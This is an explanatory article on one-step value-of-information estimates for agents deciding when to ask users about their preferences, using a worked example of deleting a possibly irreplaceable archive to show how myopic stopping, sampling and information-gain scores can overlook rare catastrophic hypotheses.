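# One-step value-of-information estimates and rare catastrophic hypotheses about human preferences

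## When an agent that is unsure what people want should ask

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person or program can expect to do by learning something before making a choice. Statisticians worked out its mathematics around 1960 for problems such as how many parts to inspect before accepting a shipment. Designers of software agents now use it to decide when an agent should ask the person it acts for what they want. Questions take up the person's time, but a wrong guess can do far more harm than a few wasted minutes. Under a common rule, the agent keeps asking until the expected benefit of one more question is smaller than the burden of answering it.

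Many agents estimate the value of each question as if they had to act immediately after hearing the answer. Such an agent can stop asking while there is still a small chance that its next action would be disastrous in the person's eyes. Stopping there is sometimes a mistake, but it can also be right, because a person who had to answer questions about every remote danger would get nothing else done.

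### Acting, holding back and asking

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used the message's text to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment. To decide between acting and not acting, Horvitz needed both this probability and four payoffs, one for each choice when the user wants the service and when the user does not. The expected payoff of each choice is the average of its two payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. One can then find the probability at which acting and not acting have equal expected payoffs.

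A bad guess by LookOut irritated its user for a moment. Suppose instead that an office agent is short of disk space and considers deleting an old archive. The agent has two hypotheses about what the user wants, called preference hypotheses, and gives each a probability.

| | The user does not need the archive (probability 0.9999) | The archive is irreplaceable (probability 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
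| Delete the archive | gains 1 | loses 999 |
| Leave the archive | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows the catastrophic hypothesis, which is improbable but would make the action that now looks best disastrous. The agent can also query the user, which subtracts 0.005 from its payoff. The user answers correctly 80% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. These numbers are made up and simple enough to do all the arithmetic by hand.

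Leave the questions aside for a moment and write *p* for the probability that the archive is irreplaceable. Deleting has an expected payoff of

$$(1-p)\times 1 - p\times 999 = 1 - 1000p,$$

and leaving the archive alone has a payoff of 0. Deleting is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is below 0.001. This figure is the action threshold, and when holding back scores 0 it has a simple general form:

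$$\text{action threshold} = \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain}+\text{loss}} = \frac{1}{1+999} = 0.001.$$

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) derives the same kind of threshold for medical diagnosis, where a doctor must decide whether a disease is probable enough to treat. The larger a possible loss is, the less probable it has to be before the agent should hold back.

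The agent's probability of 0.0001 is a tenth of the threshold, so it deletes by default, with an expected payoff of 0.9. Leaving aside whether it should have asked first, this is not reckless. If the agent deleted the archives of 10,000 users in the same position, about 9,999 of them would gain 1 and one would lose 999. The total would be 9,000 units better than if it had left all the archives alone.

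### How an answer changes the probabilities

An agent that asks needs a way to learn from what it hears. The standard one is Bayes' rule. Let *b*(θ) be the probability that the agent gives to preference hypothesis θ before it asks question *q*, and let *y* be the answer. Its new probability for θ is

$$b_y(\theta) = \frac{P(y \mid q,\theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(y \mid q,\theta')\, b(\theta')}.$$

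After the user answers, the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how probable the answer was under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The agent therefore needs a model of how the user answers questions as well as a list of things the user might want. It must estimate how probable each answer would be from a user who wants the archive kept, and from one who does not.

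With only two hypotheses, the rule is easier to use with odds. Heckerman and colleagues multiply the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is under the hypothesis than under its rival. In the archive example, the odds on the catastrophic hypothesis start at 1 to 9,999. The probability that a user warns the agent against deleting the archive is 0.8 if the archive is irreplaceable and 0.2, by mistake, if the user does not need it. A warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4 and moves the odds to 4 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.0004. If the user instead says the archive can be deleted, the odds are divided by 4 and the probability falls to about 0.000025, so one answer of each kind returns the odds to 1 to 9,999.

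Multiplying in this way is valid only if the answers are independent given the truth, meaning that a mistake in one answer doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. The archive example assumes this, as do Heckerman and colleagues in the basic version of their model. The assumption is strong when a single user is asked the same question repeatedly, because someone who has forgotten what the archive holds will probably give the same wrong answer again. It is more plausible if the agent asks several colleagues or asks about different folders.

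### What an answer is worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, gave the definitions that later work still uses. Start with the value of deciding now. If *U*(θ, *a*) is the payoff of action *a* when θ is true, an agent with beliefs *b* can expect

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a),$$

which for the archive is the 0.9 from deleting. After an answer *y* the agent would hold the beliefs *b*<sub>y</sub> and could choose again, possibly differently. The value of information is the expected payoff of deciding after the answer, minus the expected payoff of deciding now:

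$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

The sum runs over all the answers the agent might hear, each weighted by how probable the agent now thinks it is. The agent must calculate this before it asks, so it cannot assume it will hear the interesting answer.

An answer adds to this value only by changing what the agent does. If the agent would have deleted the archive anyway, Raiffa and Schlaifer assign zero value to an answer saying that it may. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a decision framework for assistants that offer help unprompted, has a slightly broader condition, under which a question can have positive value only if its answer changes the agent's beliefs, what the user has authorised it to do, or the value of its later actions. Including permission is sensible for real office software, but in the archive example the agent already has permission to delete,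 so questions can help only through its beliefs.

On average, and before the cost, information never makes the agent worse off, provided that its model of the user is right. It could always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do. There is a ceiling too. No set of questions can be worth more than learning the true preference hypothesis for certain, because an agent that knew the truth would already be choosing the best action every time. This ceiling is the value of perfect information:

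$$\mathrm{VPI} = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_a U(\theta,a) - V(b).$$

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a contract and worked out what it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid before it made its own.

A clairvoyant would also help the office agent, which could then delete the archive in the 9,999 cases out of 10,000 where this is harmless and leave it alone in the other. Its expected payoff would be 0.9999 instead of 0.9, so perfect information is worth 0.0999. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that the value of perfect information equals the expected regret of acting now, where regret is the payoff lost relative to the best action under the true hypothesis. Deleting has a regret of 999 with probability 0.0001 and zero otherwise, which again gives 0.0999.

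So resolving the remaining doubt about the archive is worth about twenty times the burden of asking a question, even though the doubt amounts to a probability of only one in ten thousand.

### When to stop

Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the query cost from the value of the information and call the result the net gain of sampling. This subtraction makes sense only if the query cost and the payoffs are in a common unit, and if one unit matters equally at every point of the range. The unit need not be money; they suggest hours of research or the number of patients cured. In the archive example, the range is very wide because the worst loss is nearly 200,000 times the query cost. A designer who misjudges how many small interruptions are as bad as one lost archive will get the wrong stopping point, even though the formula is correct.

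Once the agent has a net value for every question, it needs a stopping rule, which determines when it stops asking and acts. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states the common rule for assistants built on language models. At each turn, the agent computes the value of every candidate question, subtracts the query cost, and asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, the agent acts on its current beliefs.

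The effect of this rule depends on what *q* stands for in the formula, which can be a single question or a list of fifty. Raiffa and Schlaifer valued whole samples and looked for the sample size with the greatest net gain. A one-step, or myopic, estimate values one question on the assumption that the agent will have to decide right after the answer. Dong and colleagues compute their values this way, and Heckerman and colleagues describe the same procedure in the medical expert systems of their day. Those systems valued each test as if it were the last, performed the best one if it was worth more than it cost, and then repeated the calculation.

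Heckerman and colleagues point out that the one-step procedure contradicts itself, because it assumes that the decision-maker will act after one more test and then allows another. They also note that the decision-maker may stop testing because no single test is worth running, even though two together would be.

### Why agents look only one question ahead

Designers accept this flaw because the full calculation is usually infeasible. To value a first question properly, an agent has to consider which question it would ask next after each possible answer, and so on to the end of the conversation. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of available questions. Ten questions can be asked in more than 3.6 million orders, even before accounting for the answers.

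Better algorithms do not remove the difficulty in general. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, found efficient exact methods for variables that form a chain, but proved that the problem is NP<sup>PP</sup>-hard even for polytrees, which are networks without loops. NP<sup>PP</sup>-hard problems are thought to be much harder than the familiar NP-hard ones. Even computing the value of a given set of observations is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle. This holds even for models in which all observations are independent given one hidden cause. The archive example has that form, but it stays manageable because all its questions are equally reliable, so the agent only has to count the answers on each side.

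The problem is harder in conversation, because neither the possible questions nor the possible wishes come in a fixed list. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) model the ideal problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for a series of decisions by an agent that cannot see the true state. They judge exact planning in this model intractable, and their assistant values a question as if it would act immediately after the answer.

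The shortcut often does no harm. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which one-step analysis did not significantly reduce the accuracy of an expert system for congenital heart disease. They also cite a 1990 proof by Kalagnanam and Henrion that the one-step policy is optimal if utility is linear and the evidence is deterministic, meaning that the truth determines the answer to a question. The shortcut would also work in the archive example if the user never made mistakes, because a single question would then reveal the truth. The question's one-step value would be the full 0.0999, and the agent would ask.

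If the user is right 80% of the time, the one-step value of the same question is exactly zero. The agent therefore deletes the archive without asking, even though perfect information would be worth 0.0999 to it.

That gap does not yet prove that the agent is wrong to stop. If the probability of the catastrophic hypothesis were below about five in a million, perfect information would be worth less than the 0.005 cost of one question, so no series of questions could be worth asking and stopping at once would be correct. In the archive example, the probability is one in ten thousand and perfect information is worth 0.0999. Whether the agent stops too early there depends on whether some series of fallible answers can recover enough of that value to cover the cost of asking.

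## Why the value of one more question can come out as zero

One answer from the user recovers none of that value, but two can recover part of it. If an answer leaves the probability below the action threshold of 0.001, the agent does what it would have done anyway.

### One answer, then two

Before it asks, the agent works through both answers it might hear. It expects a warning with a probability of about 0.2, almost entirely because users who do not need the archive sometimes answer wrongly. At the probability of 0.0004 that follows a warning, deleting has an expected payoff of 0.6. At the 0.000025 that follows a reassuring answer, it has an expected payoff of 0.975. Both figures beat the 0 from leaving the archive alone, so the agent would delete it in either case. Its average payoff over the two answers is

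$$0.20006\times 0.6001 + 0.79994\times 0.9750 \approx 0.9,$$

which is what it expected before asking. The match is exact apart from rounding, because the two new probabilities average out to the old one and the payoff from deleting is a straight-line function of that probability. The value of the question is therefore zero. Once the agent subtracts the query cost of 0.005, asking looks like a small waste, and it deletes the archive.

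The warning would still have been evidence. It would have reduced the expected payoff of deleting by a third, but that would not have been enough to reverse the decision.

The agent can instead value two questions together. One warning and one reassurance cancel out, and two reassurances only make deleting look safer. Two warnings raise the odds from 1:9,999 to 16:9,999, a probability of about 0.0016. Deleting then has an expected payoff of about −0.6, so the agent leaves the archive alone.

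Among a million users, a hundred have irreplaceable archives, and 64 of them give two warnings. Saving their archives is worth 64 × 999, or 63,936. But 39,996 users who do not need their archives also give two warnings by mistake, and each of them forgoes a gain of 1. The difference is 23,940, or about 0.024 per user. Asking the two questions subtracts 0.01 per user, which leaves a net gain of about 0.014.

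Either question alone is worth nothing, but the two together are worth 0.024. This is the case Heckerman and colleagues warned of. The first question is useful because it prepares for the second. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) describes a related effect in economics, where the promise of free information later can lead people to acquire more information now.

### How many answers it takes

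With a likelihood ratio of *r*, each warning multiplies the odds on the catastrophic hypothesis by *r*. To find how many warnings in a row would reverse the decision, take the ratio of the threshold odds to the current odds and ask how many multiplications by *r* cover it. Writing *t* for the action threshold and *p* for the current probability,

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\log\left(\dfrac{t/(1-t)}{p/(1-p)}\right)}{\log r}.$$

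In the archive example, the ratio of odds is 9,999/999, or about 10, and log 10 / log 4 is about 1.66, so the agent needs two warnings. If some answers are reassuring, it needs two more warnings than reassurances.

Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, use the same quantity for any choice between two actions in two possible states of the world. They add up the log likelihood ratios of all the answers, and the decision changes when the total crosses the gap between the current and threshold log odds. They note that samples too small to cross that gap are worthless.

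The formula has a plainer reading when holding back scores 0. The threshold odds are then the gain divided by the loss, and the ratio inside the logarithm becomes

$$\frac{(1-p)\times\text{gain}}{p\times\text{loss}},$$

the expected gain from acting divided by the expected loss from acting. For the archive that is 0.9999 divided by 0.0999. A single warning cannot reverse the decision as long as the expected gain is more than *r* times the expected loss.

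This also limits how much value a one-step estimate of zero can leave out. The expected loss from acting is the value of perfect information, so the omitted value is at most the expected gain divided by *r*. With an expected gain of 1 and a likelihood ratio of 4, the limit is about 0.25. An agent that stops too early may be taking a terrible risk with one particular user's archive, but on average it forfeits at most a quarter of the expected gain. The weaker the answers are, the closer the limit is to the whole expected gain.

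The value of one more question depends a good deal on how reliable the answers are. The table varies only how often the user answers correctly, and keeps the archive's probability, payoffs and query cost fixed.

| User answers correctly | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Warnings needed in a row | One-step agent | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 12 | deletes at once | deletes at once |
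| 60% | 1.5 | 6 | deletes at once | asks, for a small net gain |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | deletes at once | asks |
| 90% | 9 | 2 | deletes at once | asks |
| 95% | 19 | 1 | asks | asks |

In the 90% row, one warning from the user raises the probability to 0.0009, just short of the threshold, so one question is still worth exactly zero. Two questions to the same user are worth 0.071. An agent that looks only one step ahead assigns zero value both to a source whose answer would almost change its decision and to a source with no information.

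### When stopping is a mistake

Stopping can be correct even when the one-step value is zero. In the 55% row, the agent stops for a bad reason but gets the right result, because no series of such weak answers would be worth collecting. Stopping at a one-step value of zero is premature if some longer plan of questions is worth carrying out, and correct otherwise.

The ceiling set by perfect information is a quick test, but it can only rule questions out. If a question about the archive cost more than 0.0999, even a perfect planner would act at once. The planner would already act without asking at a cost of about 0.045 per question, because it needs several fallible answers to learn most of what a clairvoyant could tell it in one. A question in the archive example costs 0.005, a ninth of that lower threshold, so stopping there is clearly premature.

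The same distinction applies if the query cost stays at 0.005 and the probability changes. The boundaries below are approximate.

| Probability that the archive is irreplaceable | One-step agent | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.000011 | deletes at once | deletes at once |
| 0.000011 to 0.00026 | deletes at once | asks |
| 0.00026 to 0.004 | asks | asks |
| above 0.004 | leaves the archive at once | asks, unless the archive is almost certainly irreplaceable |

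The first boundary is higher than the five in a million at which perfect information is worth exactly one question. At a probability of one in 100,000, perfect information is worth 0.00999, or nearly two questions. The most efficient way of asking, which is to stop as soon as reassurances outnumber warnings, would recover about 0.0075 of that value but lose about 0.0083 on the questions, so it is better to delete at once.

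The second row is the region of premature stopping, and the archive's probability of 0.0001 is well inside it. An agent in the third row can also enter this region after it starts asking. If it starts at 0.0005, its first question has a high one-step value. A reassuring answer then lowers the probability to 0.000125, and the agent stops asking and deletes, relying on a single answer from someone who is wrong one time in five.

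In the last row, the agent is too cautious. It leaves the archive alone at a probability of 0.005, and one reassuring answer would lower this only to about 0.00125, which is still above the threshold. The question therefore has a one-step value of zero again, so the agent never asks and never frees the disk space, although 995 users in 1,000 would have been glad of it.

Changing the loss has a less obvious effect. With the probability fixed at 0.0001, the agent stops too early for losses between roughly 110 and 2,560. Larger losses bring the threshold down so far that one warning is enough to cross it, and the one-step estimate comes out right. This is less comforting than it sounds, since worse disasters are often also less likely. If the loss grows tenfold and the probability falls to a tenth, the expected loss stays the same and so, almost exactly, does the number of warnings needed. (How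 much evidence an agent should demand as the loss grows is a separate matter, for the section on stakes.)

### Increasing returns to information

Economists have known about this effect since 1984, when Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. Most goods have diminishing returns, so the first unit is worth the most. Radner and Stiglitz gave conditions under which the first small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin. A large enough amount is still useful, so the value must start flat and become steeper later, giving information increasing returns over some range.

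In the archive example, if the agent may ask only one question, the value of the answer depends on how reliable the user is. At 50% reliability the answer is no better than chance, and its value is zero. The value stays at zero until reliability reaches about 91%, then rises linearly to 0.0999 at 100%. The answer therefore has no value for this decision over more than four fifths of the range from 50% to 100%. *On the Economic Value of Signals* (Bagh and Kusunose, 2019) likewise shows that a marginal improvement in a signal can be worth nothing even when the signal is already informative.

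Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain that buyers consequently do not purchase small quantities of information. As the price falls, demand jumps from nothing to a substantial amount. A buyer who checks only whether the first unit is worth its price will never find out that a larger purchase would have been worth the price.

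Radner and Stiglitz had assumed a finite number of possible states and signals. Chade and Schlee mainly study when the result holds, and they extend it to a general setting under two kinds of condition. The first requires the decision-maker's best action to change smoothly as the information improves, starting from a single action taken when there is no information. The second requires the information's probabilities to change smoothly too, so that a small improvement cannot suddenly reveal a great deal.

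Each condition rules out a case that matters to an agent asking questions. If the agent is exactly indifferent between its options, the slightest evidence changes which one it prefers, and in one of Chade and Schlee's examples information has a positive marginal value from the start. The archive agent would be indifferent at a probability of exactly 0.001. In another example, a signal rarely appears but proves the truth when it does, and a small amount of that kind of information is also valuable.

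Chade and Schlee argue that the effect persists whatever units we use to measure information, when information has zero marginal value at the start and a positive marginal cost. They call their own conditions strong, but conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any reasonably general model.

The one-step estimate is safer in a large class of problems. *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013) studies the problem of estimating a quantity when the loss is the square of the error. It shows that, for several standard families of probability distributions, each further signal is worth less than the one before. An agent choosing a room temperature is in roughly this situation, because every answer moves its best setting a little and so has some value. If the next answer is not worth its cost, a buyer fixing the sample size in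 advance can conclude that later ones are not worth theirs. Deleting an archive is different because the agent can only delete it or keep it, so one answer may not change its choice.

### What repeated questions are worth

Suppose that the agent decides in advance how many questions to ask about the archive, and chooses only after hearing all the answers.

| Questions | Value of all the answers | Added by the last question | Value less query costs |
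|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0239 | 0.0239 | 0.0139 |
| 3 | 0.0431 | 0.0192 | 0.0281 |
| 4 | 0.0546 | 0.0115 | 0.0346 |
| 5 | 0.0669 | 0.0123 | 0.0419 |
| 6 | 0.0731 | 0.0061 | 0.0431 |
| 7 | 0.0804 | 0.0074 | 0.0454 |
| 8 | 0.0839 | 0.0034 | 0.0439 |

The one-step agent considers only the first row, but asking seven questions is best, with a net gain of 0.045. An agent that planned ahead and could stop partway would do even better.

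After the flat start, returns diminish, though unevenly. Moscarini and Smith prove that with finitely many states and actions, the value of a further answer eventually falls roughly exponentially. Their proof excludes evidence that always comes in equal steps, as the archive user's answers do, which is why the fifth question can add slightly more than the fourth. Returns still diminish overall, because every two further questions close about two fifths of the remaining gap to perfect information.

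Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, study this shape for the problem of finding the best of several options with a limited budget of measurements. They call the value "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once each option has had enough measurements. Before that point, spreading the budget evenly can waste it. When there are many identical options, ignoring some completely is often better.

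The same problem arises when an office agent has ten archives like this one and can ask ten questions. Asking one question about each archive is worth nothing in total. Asking three questions about each of two archives and four about a third is instead worth 0.141, even though the agent asks nothing about the other seven.

Powell's annotated list of his group's papers, *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, calls the pattern an S-curve. It says that the knowledge gradient, a method that always takes the measurement with the highest one-step value, can learn poorly when the curve starts flat. Frazier and Powell's alternative, KG(\*), chooses by the highest average value per measurement over a whole run. For the archive, that average is highest with three questions, at 0.0144 per question. This is nearly three times the query cost, so an agent using a stopping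 rule based on the average would ask.

The same list also describes good results for the ordinary knowledge gradient, which the group proved optimal in the limit of many measurements for problems of this type with normally distributed beliefs. Those results concern an agent with a fixed number of measurements that it will make anyway, so a misjudged measurement makes it somewhat less efficient but doesn't stop it from measuring. The archive agent uses its one-step value to decide whether to ask at all, so it stops asking the first time that value is misleadingly zero.

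### Better questions instead of more questions

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. He measures the amount of information by how much the answers are expected to change the decision-maker's beliefs, for example by the expected fall in entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Many experiments supply the same amount of information in this sense, and Whitmeyer lets the decision-maker have whichever is best for the decision at hand. The value of information then has diminishing returns throughout, and even the smallest amount has a positive marginal value.

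The proof uses a mixture of experiments. Someone limited to a hundredth of the information in a perfect test can run that test one time in a hundred and otherwise learn nothing. On average, this gives a hundredth of the perfect test's value, which is above zero. The best experiment within the same limit must do at least as well.

If the experiments are instead the worst available for the decision, Whitmeyer finds that the value of information again starts flat for almost every initial belief. Both results concern the same decision-maker and the same measure of information, so the disagreement with Radner and Stiglitz is largely about who chooses the form of the question.

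In the archive example, the agent could also check a register of legal holds that lists 9% of irreplaceable archives and no others. Looking up an archive supplies about 0.00012 bits of information on average, almost exactly as much as asking the user, who is right 80% of the time. But if the archive is listed, the agent knows it is irreplaceable and leaves it alone, so the lookup is worth 9% of 0.0999, or about 0.009. At the same cost of 0.005, even the one-step agent would check the register, although the register misses 91% of the archives that need protection.

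An agent that can only ask weak questions cannot use Whitmeyer's result in this way. A warning from its user multiplies the odds by 4 however it words the question, and none of its questions resembles the register. It could imitate the mixture by asking all seven questions in one case out of ten and none in the others, which would average 0.7 questions and have a positive value. But it has to evaluate the seven questions together to see that value, and an agent that can do that might as well ask them every time.

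An agent that uses one-step estimates can avoid a misleading zero by valuing several weak questions together, or by looking for a check that rarely finds anything but is conclusive when it does. Grouping questions doesn't help if the user would simply repeat their first answer, because two questions are then worth no more than one and the zero is correct.

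## How sampling and information-gain scores lose rare hypotheses

An agent that values several questions together will find it worthwhile to ask about the archive, but only if its calculation includes the possibility that the archive is irreplaceable. Planning further ahead does not correct two other problems. Many agents have too many hypotheses to calculate with all of them, so they use a random sample, which can easily miss a hypothesis with a one-in-ten-thousand probability. Others ignore payoffs and choose questions by how much uncertainty the answers would remove.

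### A hypothesis missing from the sample

The archive example has only two hypotheses, but a realistic agent may have to consider millions of combinations of wishes. It can sample *N* of them according to their probabilities and use the sample in place of its full beliefs. Each draw misses the catastrophic hypothesis with probability 0.9999, so all *N* draws miss it with probability 0.9999<sup>*N*</sup>.

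| Number of draws | Chance that the catastrophic hypothesis is absent |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

A hypothesis missing from the sample contributes nothing to any estimate. If the user does not need the archive under any sampled hypothesis, deleting it appears certain to gain 1, and even perfect information appears to be worth nothing. Planning fifty questions ahead with the same sample does not change that estimate.

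A small sample that does include the hypothesis overstates its probability. One copy among 100 draws puts the probability at 0.01, a hundred times too high, and the agent leaves the archive alone. Over many samples of 100 draws, the estimated probability averages out to the true one, but the estimated value of perfect information averages about 0.01, a tenth of the true figure. When a sample includes the hypothesis, the agent would already leave the archive alone, so perfect information can recover at most the forgone gain of 1. That is too little to offset the many samples in which the estimated value is zero.

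An agent can also lose a hypothesis after it starts asking questions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the particle filter, a common way for robots to track their beliefs. Each particle is one hypothesis. After new evidence, the filter redraws the set, favouring particles that fit the evidence, and those with negligible weight may disappear.

Suppose the office agent has 10,000 particles, one of which represents an irreplaceable archive. After a reassuring answer, the redrawn set contains an average of 0.25 copies of that particle, so it has about a 78% chance of disappearing. If the next answer is a warning, Bayes' rule would return the archive's probability to its starting value, but a filter that has lost the particle has no copy left to multiply. If the warning comes first, the chance of losing the particle over the two answers is only about 41%, although the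 order should make no difference.

Some systems represent uncertainty with a formula instead of a fixed sample. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) use a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution over a few parameters to represent the uncertainty of a neural network that predicts people's preferences. Drawing more samples then takes little computation, but a single bell curve cannot represent a small, separate cluster of dangerous possibilities.

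The payoff from deleting the archive has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 10. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts the probability of a loss at 46%, but the probability of losing 999 at practically zero. It also puts the value of perfect information at about 3.6 instead of the true 0.0999. An agent using this curve would ask too often, while one that fitted its curve to a sample without the catastrophic hypothesis would not ask at all.

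### Drawing hypotheses by their stakes

Importance sampling addresses the small chance of drawing a rare hypothesis by drawing important hypotheses more often than their probabilities warrant. To correct for this, the agent weights each draw by the hypothesis's true probability divided by its chance of being drawn.

For the archive, the agent can draw each hypothesis in proportion to its probability times the size of the gain or loss from deleting. This product is 0.9999 × 1 for the harmless hypothesis and 0.0001 × 999, or 0.0999, for the catastrophic one, which therefore gets about 9% of the draws. A sample of 32 then has a 95% chance of including the catastrophic hypothesis, whereas ordinary sampling needs 30,000 draws for the same chance. To correct for the changed sampling rates, the agent gives each catastrophic draw a weight of 0.0011 and each harmless one a weight of 1.1. In a typical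 sample of 100, nine draws are catastrophic, and the weighted estimate of their probability is 0.000099, close to the true 0.0001. Without the weights, the agent would estimate that probability at 9% and decide not to delete the archive.

Thrun, Langford and Verma, in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, applied sampling by stakes to robots. Their example is engine failures on the Space Shuttle, which are extremely unlikely but may ruin the mission if the system fails to track them. Their filter draws particles in proportion to probability times risk, where the risk of a state is the extra future harm from losing track of it.

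In one test, a simulated rover's wheel jammed against a rock, and later a gear broke on another wheel. With 1,000 particles, the risk-sensitive filter identified the faults with practically no error, while the ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000. This test used a hand-tuned loss function. Another test used data from a robot in a home for elderly people, recorded at dinner time. After the robot lost track of its position, it crossed forbidden boundaries an average of 57 times with the risk-sensitive filter and 96 times with the ordinary one, using almost the same amount of computation.

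The method requires that the agent have at least a rough idea of the loss under each hypothesis before it draws its sample, and that every possible hypothesis have some chance of being drawn. *A Bayesian Approach to Low-Thrust Maneuvering Spacecraft Tracking* (2024) states the second condition for tracking spacecraft that manoeuvre unexpectedly: the sampling distribution must be positive wherever the true posterior probability is positive.

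Weights can correct for proposing a hypothesis too rarely, but they cannot add one that nobody proposed. If the agent's designer never considered that a court might demand certain archives, reweighting will not introduce that possibility. This limitation matters especially for language-model assistants such as REVOIR, which work with a small set of hypotheses.

### Counting bits instead of payoffs

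Even an agent with a complete list of hypotheses can overlook the danger if it scores questions by information gain. This score measures how much an answer is expected to reduce entropy. In the notation used for the value of information,

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(b)-\sum_y P(y\mid q,b)\,H(b_y), \qquad H(b)=-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta).$$

These formulas do not include the payoff *U*. Zhou and Biyik nevertheless call information gain the state of the art for choosing questions in low-dimensional reward learning.

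The archive shows what the score leaves out. Suppose that losing an irreplaceable archive cost 9 instead of 999, with everything else unchanged.

| | Loss of 999 | Loss of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.0015 bits | 0.0015 bits |
| Information gain of one question | 0.00012 bits | 0.00012 bits |
| Value of perfect information | 0.0999 | 0.0009 |
| Best plan at a query cost of 0.005 | ask | delete at once |

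Assigning a fixed value to each bit of information would not fix this, because removing all the uncertainty is worth about 68 units per bit when the loss is 999 and only 0.6 when it is 9.

Choosing questions by information gain can also make the agent ask about things that matter little. Suppose the agent also has to write a report and has no idea whether the user wants a PDF or plain text. Choosing the wrong format means a loss of 0.001. One question about the format, again answered correctly 80% of the time, provides 0.28 bits, more than 2,000 times as much as a question about the archive. An agent that always asks the most informative question will keep asking about the format until one choice is seven answers ahead, which takes about twelve questions on average. If it can ask only seven questions, it will never ask about the archive.

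Confidence cutoffs fail more simply. An agent that stops asking once one hypothesis reaches 99% will never ask about the archive, because it is already 99.99% sure that the user does not need it. In the archive example, the agent would need a cutoff of about 99.999% to stop when further questions are no longer worthwhile. If the loss were only 9, the same cutoff would make the agent ask at least two questions, at a cost of 0.01, to remove an expected loss of 0.0009.

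### Information gain in experiments

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents an early method of using information gain to choose questions for people who design reward functions, the formulas that score an agent's behaviour. In the paper's example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking agent until it picks the right flight in a test. The agent never wrongly picks an overnight flight, so she forgets to penalise them, and it later buys one. Inverse reward design, an earlier method, treats Alice's formula only as evidence of what she wants in the situations she tested. The active version also asks her questions.

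The agent can ask Alice two kinds of question. In a discrete query, it shows her a small set of reward functions and asks her to choose the best. In a feature query, it fixes most of the weights in a reward function and asks her to set the rest, for example the penalty for an overnight flight. In both cases, the agent looks for the query with the highest expected information gain about her true reward function.

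The experiments used a simulated designer, 20 queries per run and, in most cases, a million candidate reward functions. In one task the agent chose among 100 flights described by 20 features, and in the other it looked for a route across a 10-by-10 grid. After each query, the researchers measured the agent's remaining uncertainty and its regret in 100 new environments. Randomly chosen small queries did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five queries. Choosing queries by information gain improved the results substantially, and the agent often recovered the true reward function completely.

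These results show good average performance, but the experiments did not include a rare disaster. Mindermann and colleagues estimated information gain from 5,000 samples, which would 61% of the time miss a hypothesis whose probability is 0.0001. They separately kept exact probabilities for all the candidate reward functions, so each answer could still change the probability of a missed hypothesis, but that hypothesis had no influence on which question was asked. The sample worked even though it covered at most 0.5% of the candidates, probably because similar reward functions can stand in for one another, but a catastrophic hypothesis may have no similar candidates.

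One of their results is a reason not to stop asking questions when uncertainty is low. When the agent wrongly assumed that the true reward function was linear, its uncertainty fell but its regret in new environments stayed high. They also note that the agent cannot learn the weight of a feature that was absent from the training environment, so a danger involving that feature can go unnoticed however many questions the agent asks.

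Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from demonstrations instead of answers. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), the agent uses information gain to choose where each demonstration starts. One of the paper's test grids has a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. All moves there are equally good, so the expert chooses at random. A rival method, which starts demonstrations where the expert's next move is hardest to predict, selected only the jail. Information gain subtracts the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the reward function, so it does not favor the jail.

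In both kinds of grid tested, information gain left less uncertainty about the rewards and produced better behaviour than the baselines. The estimate used only 20 sampled reward functions, which would miss a one-in-ten-thousand hypothesis 99.8% of the time. The unknown rewards in these grids came from uniform or bell-shaped distributions, so a small sample could represent them reasonably well.

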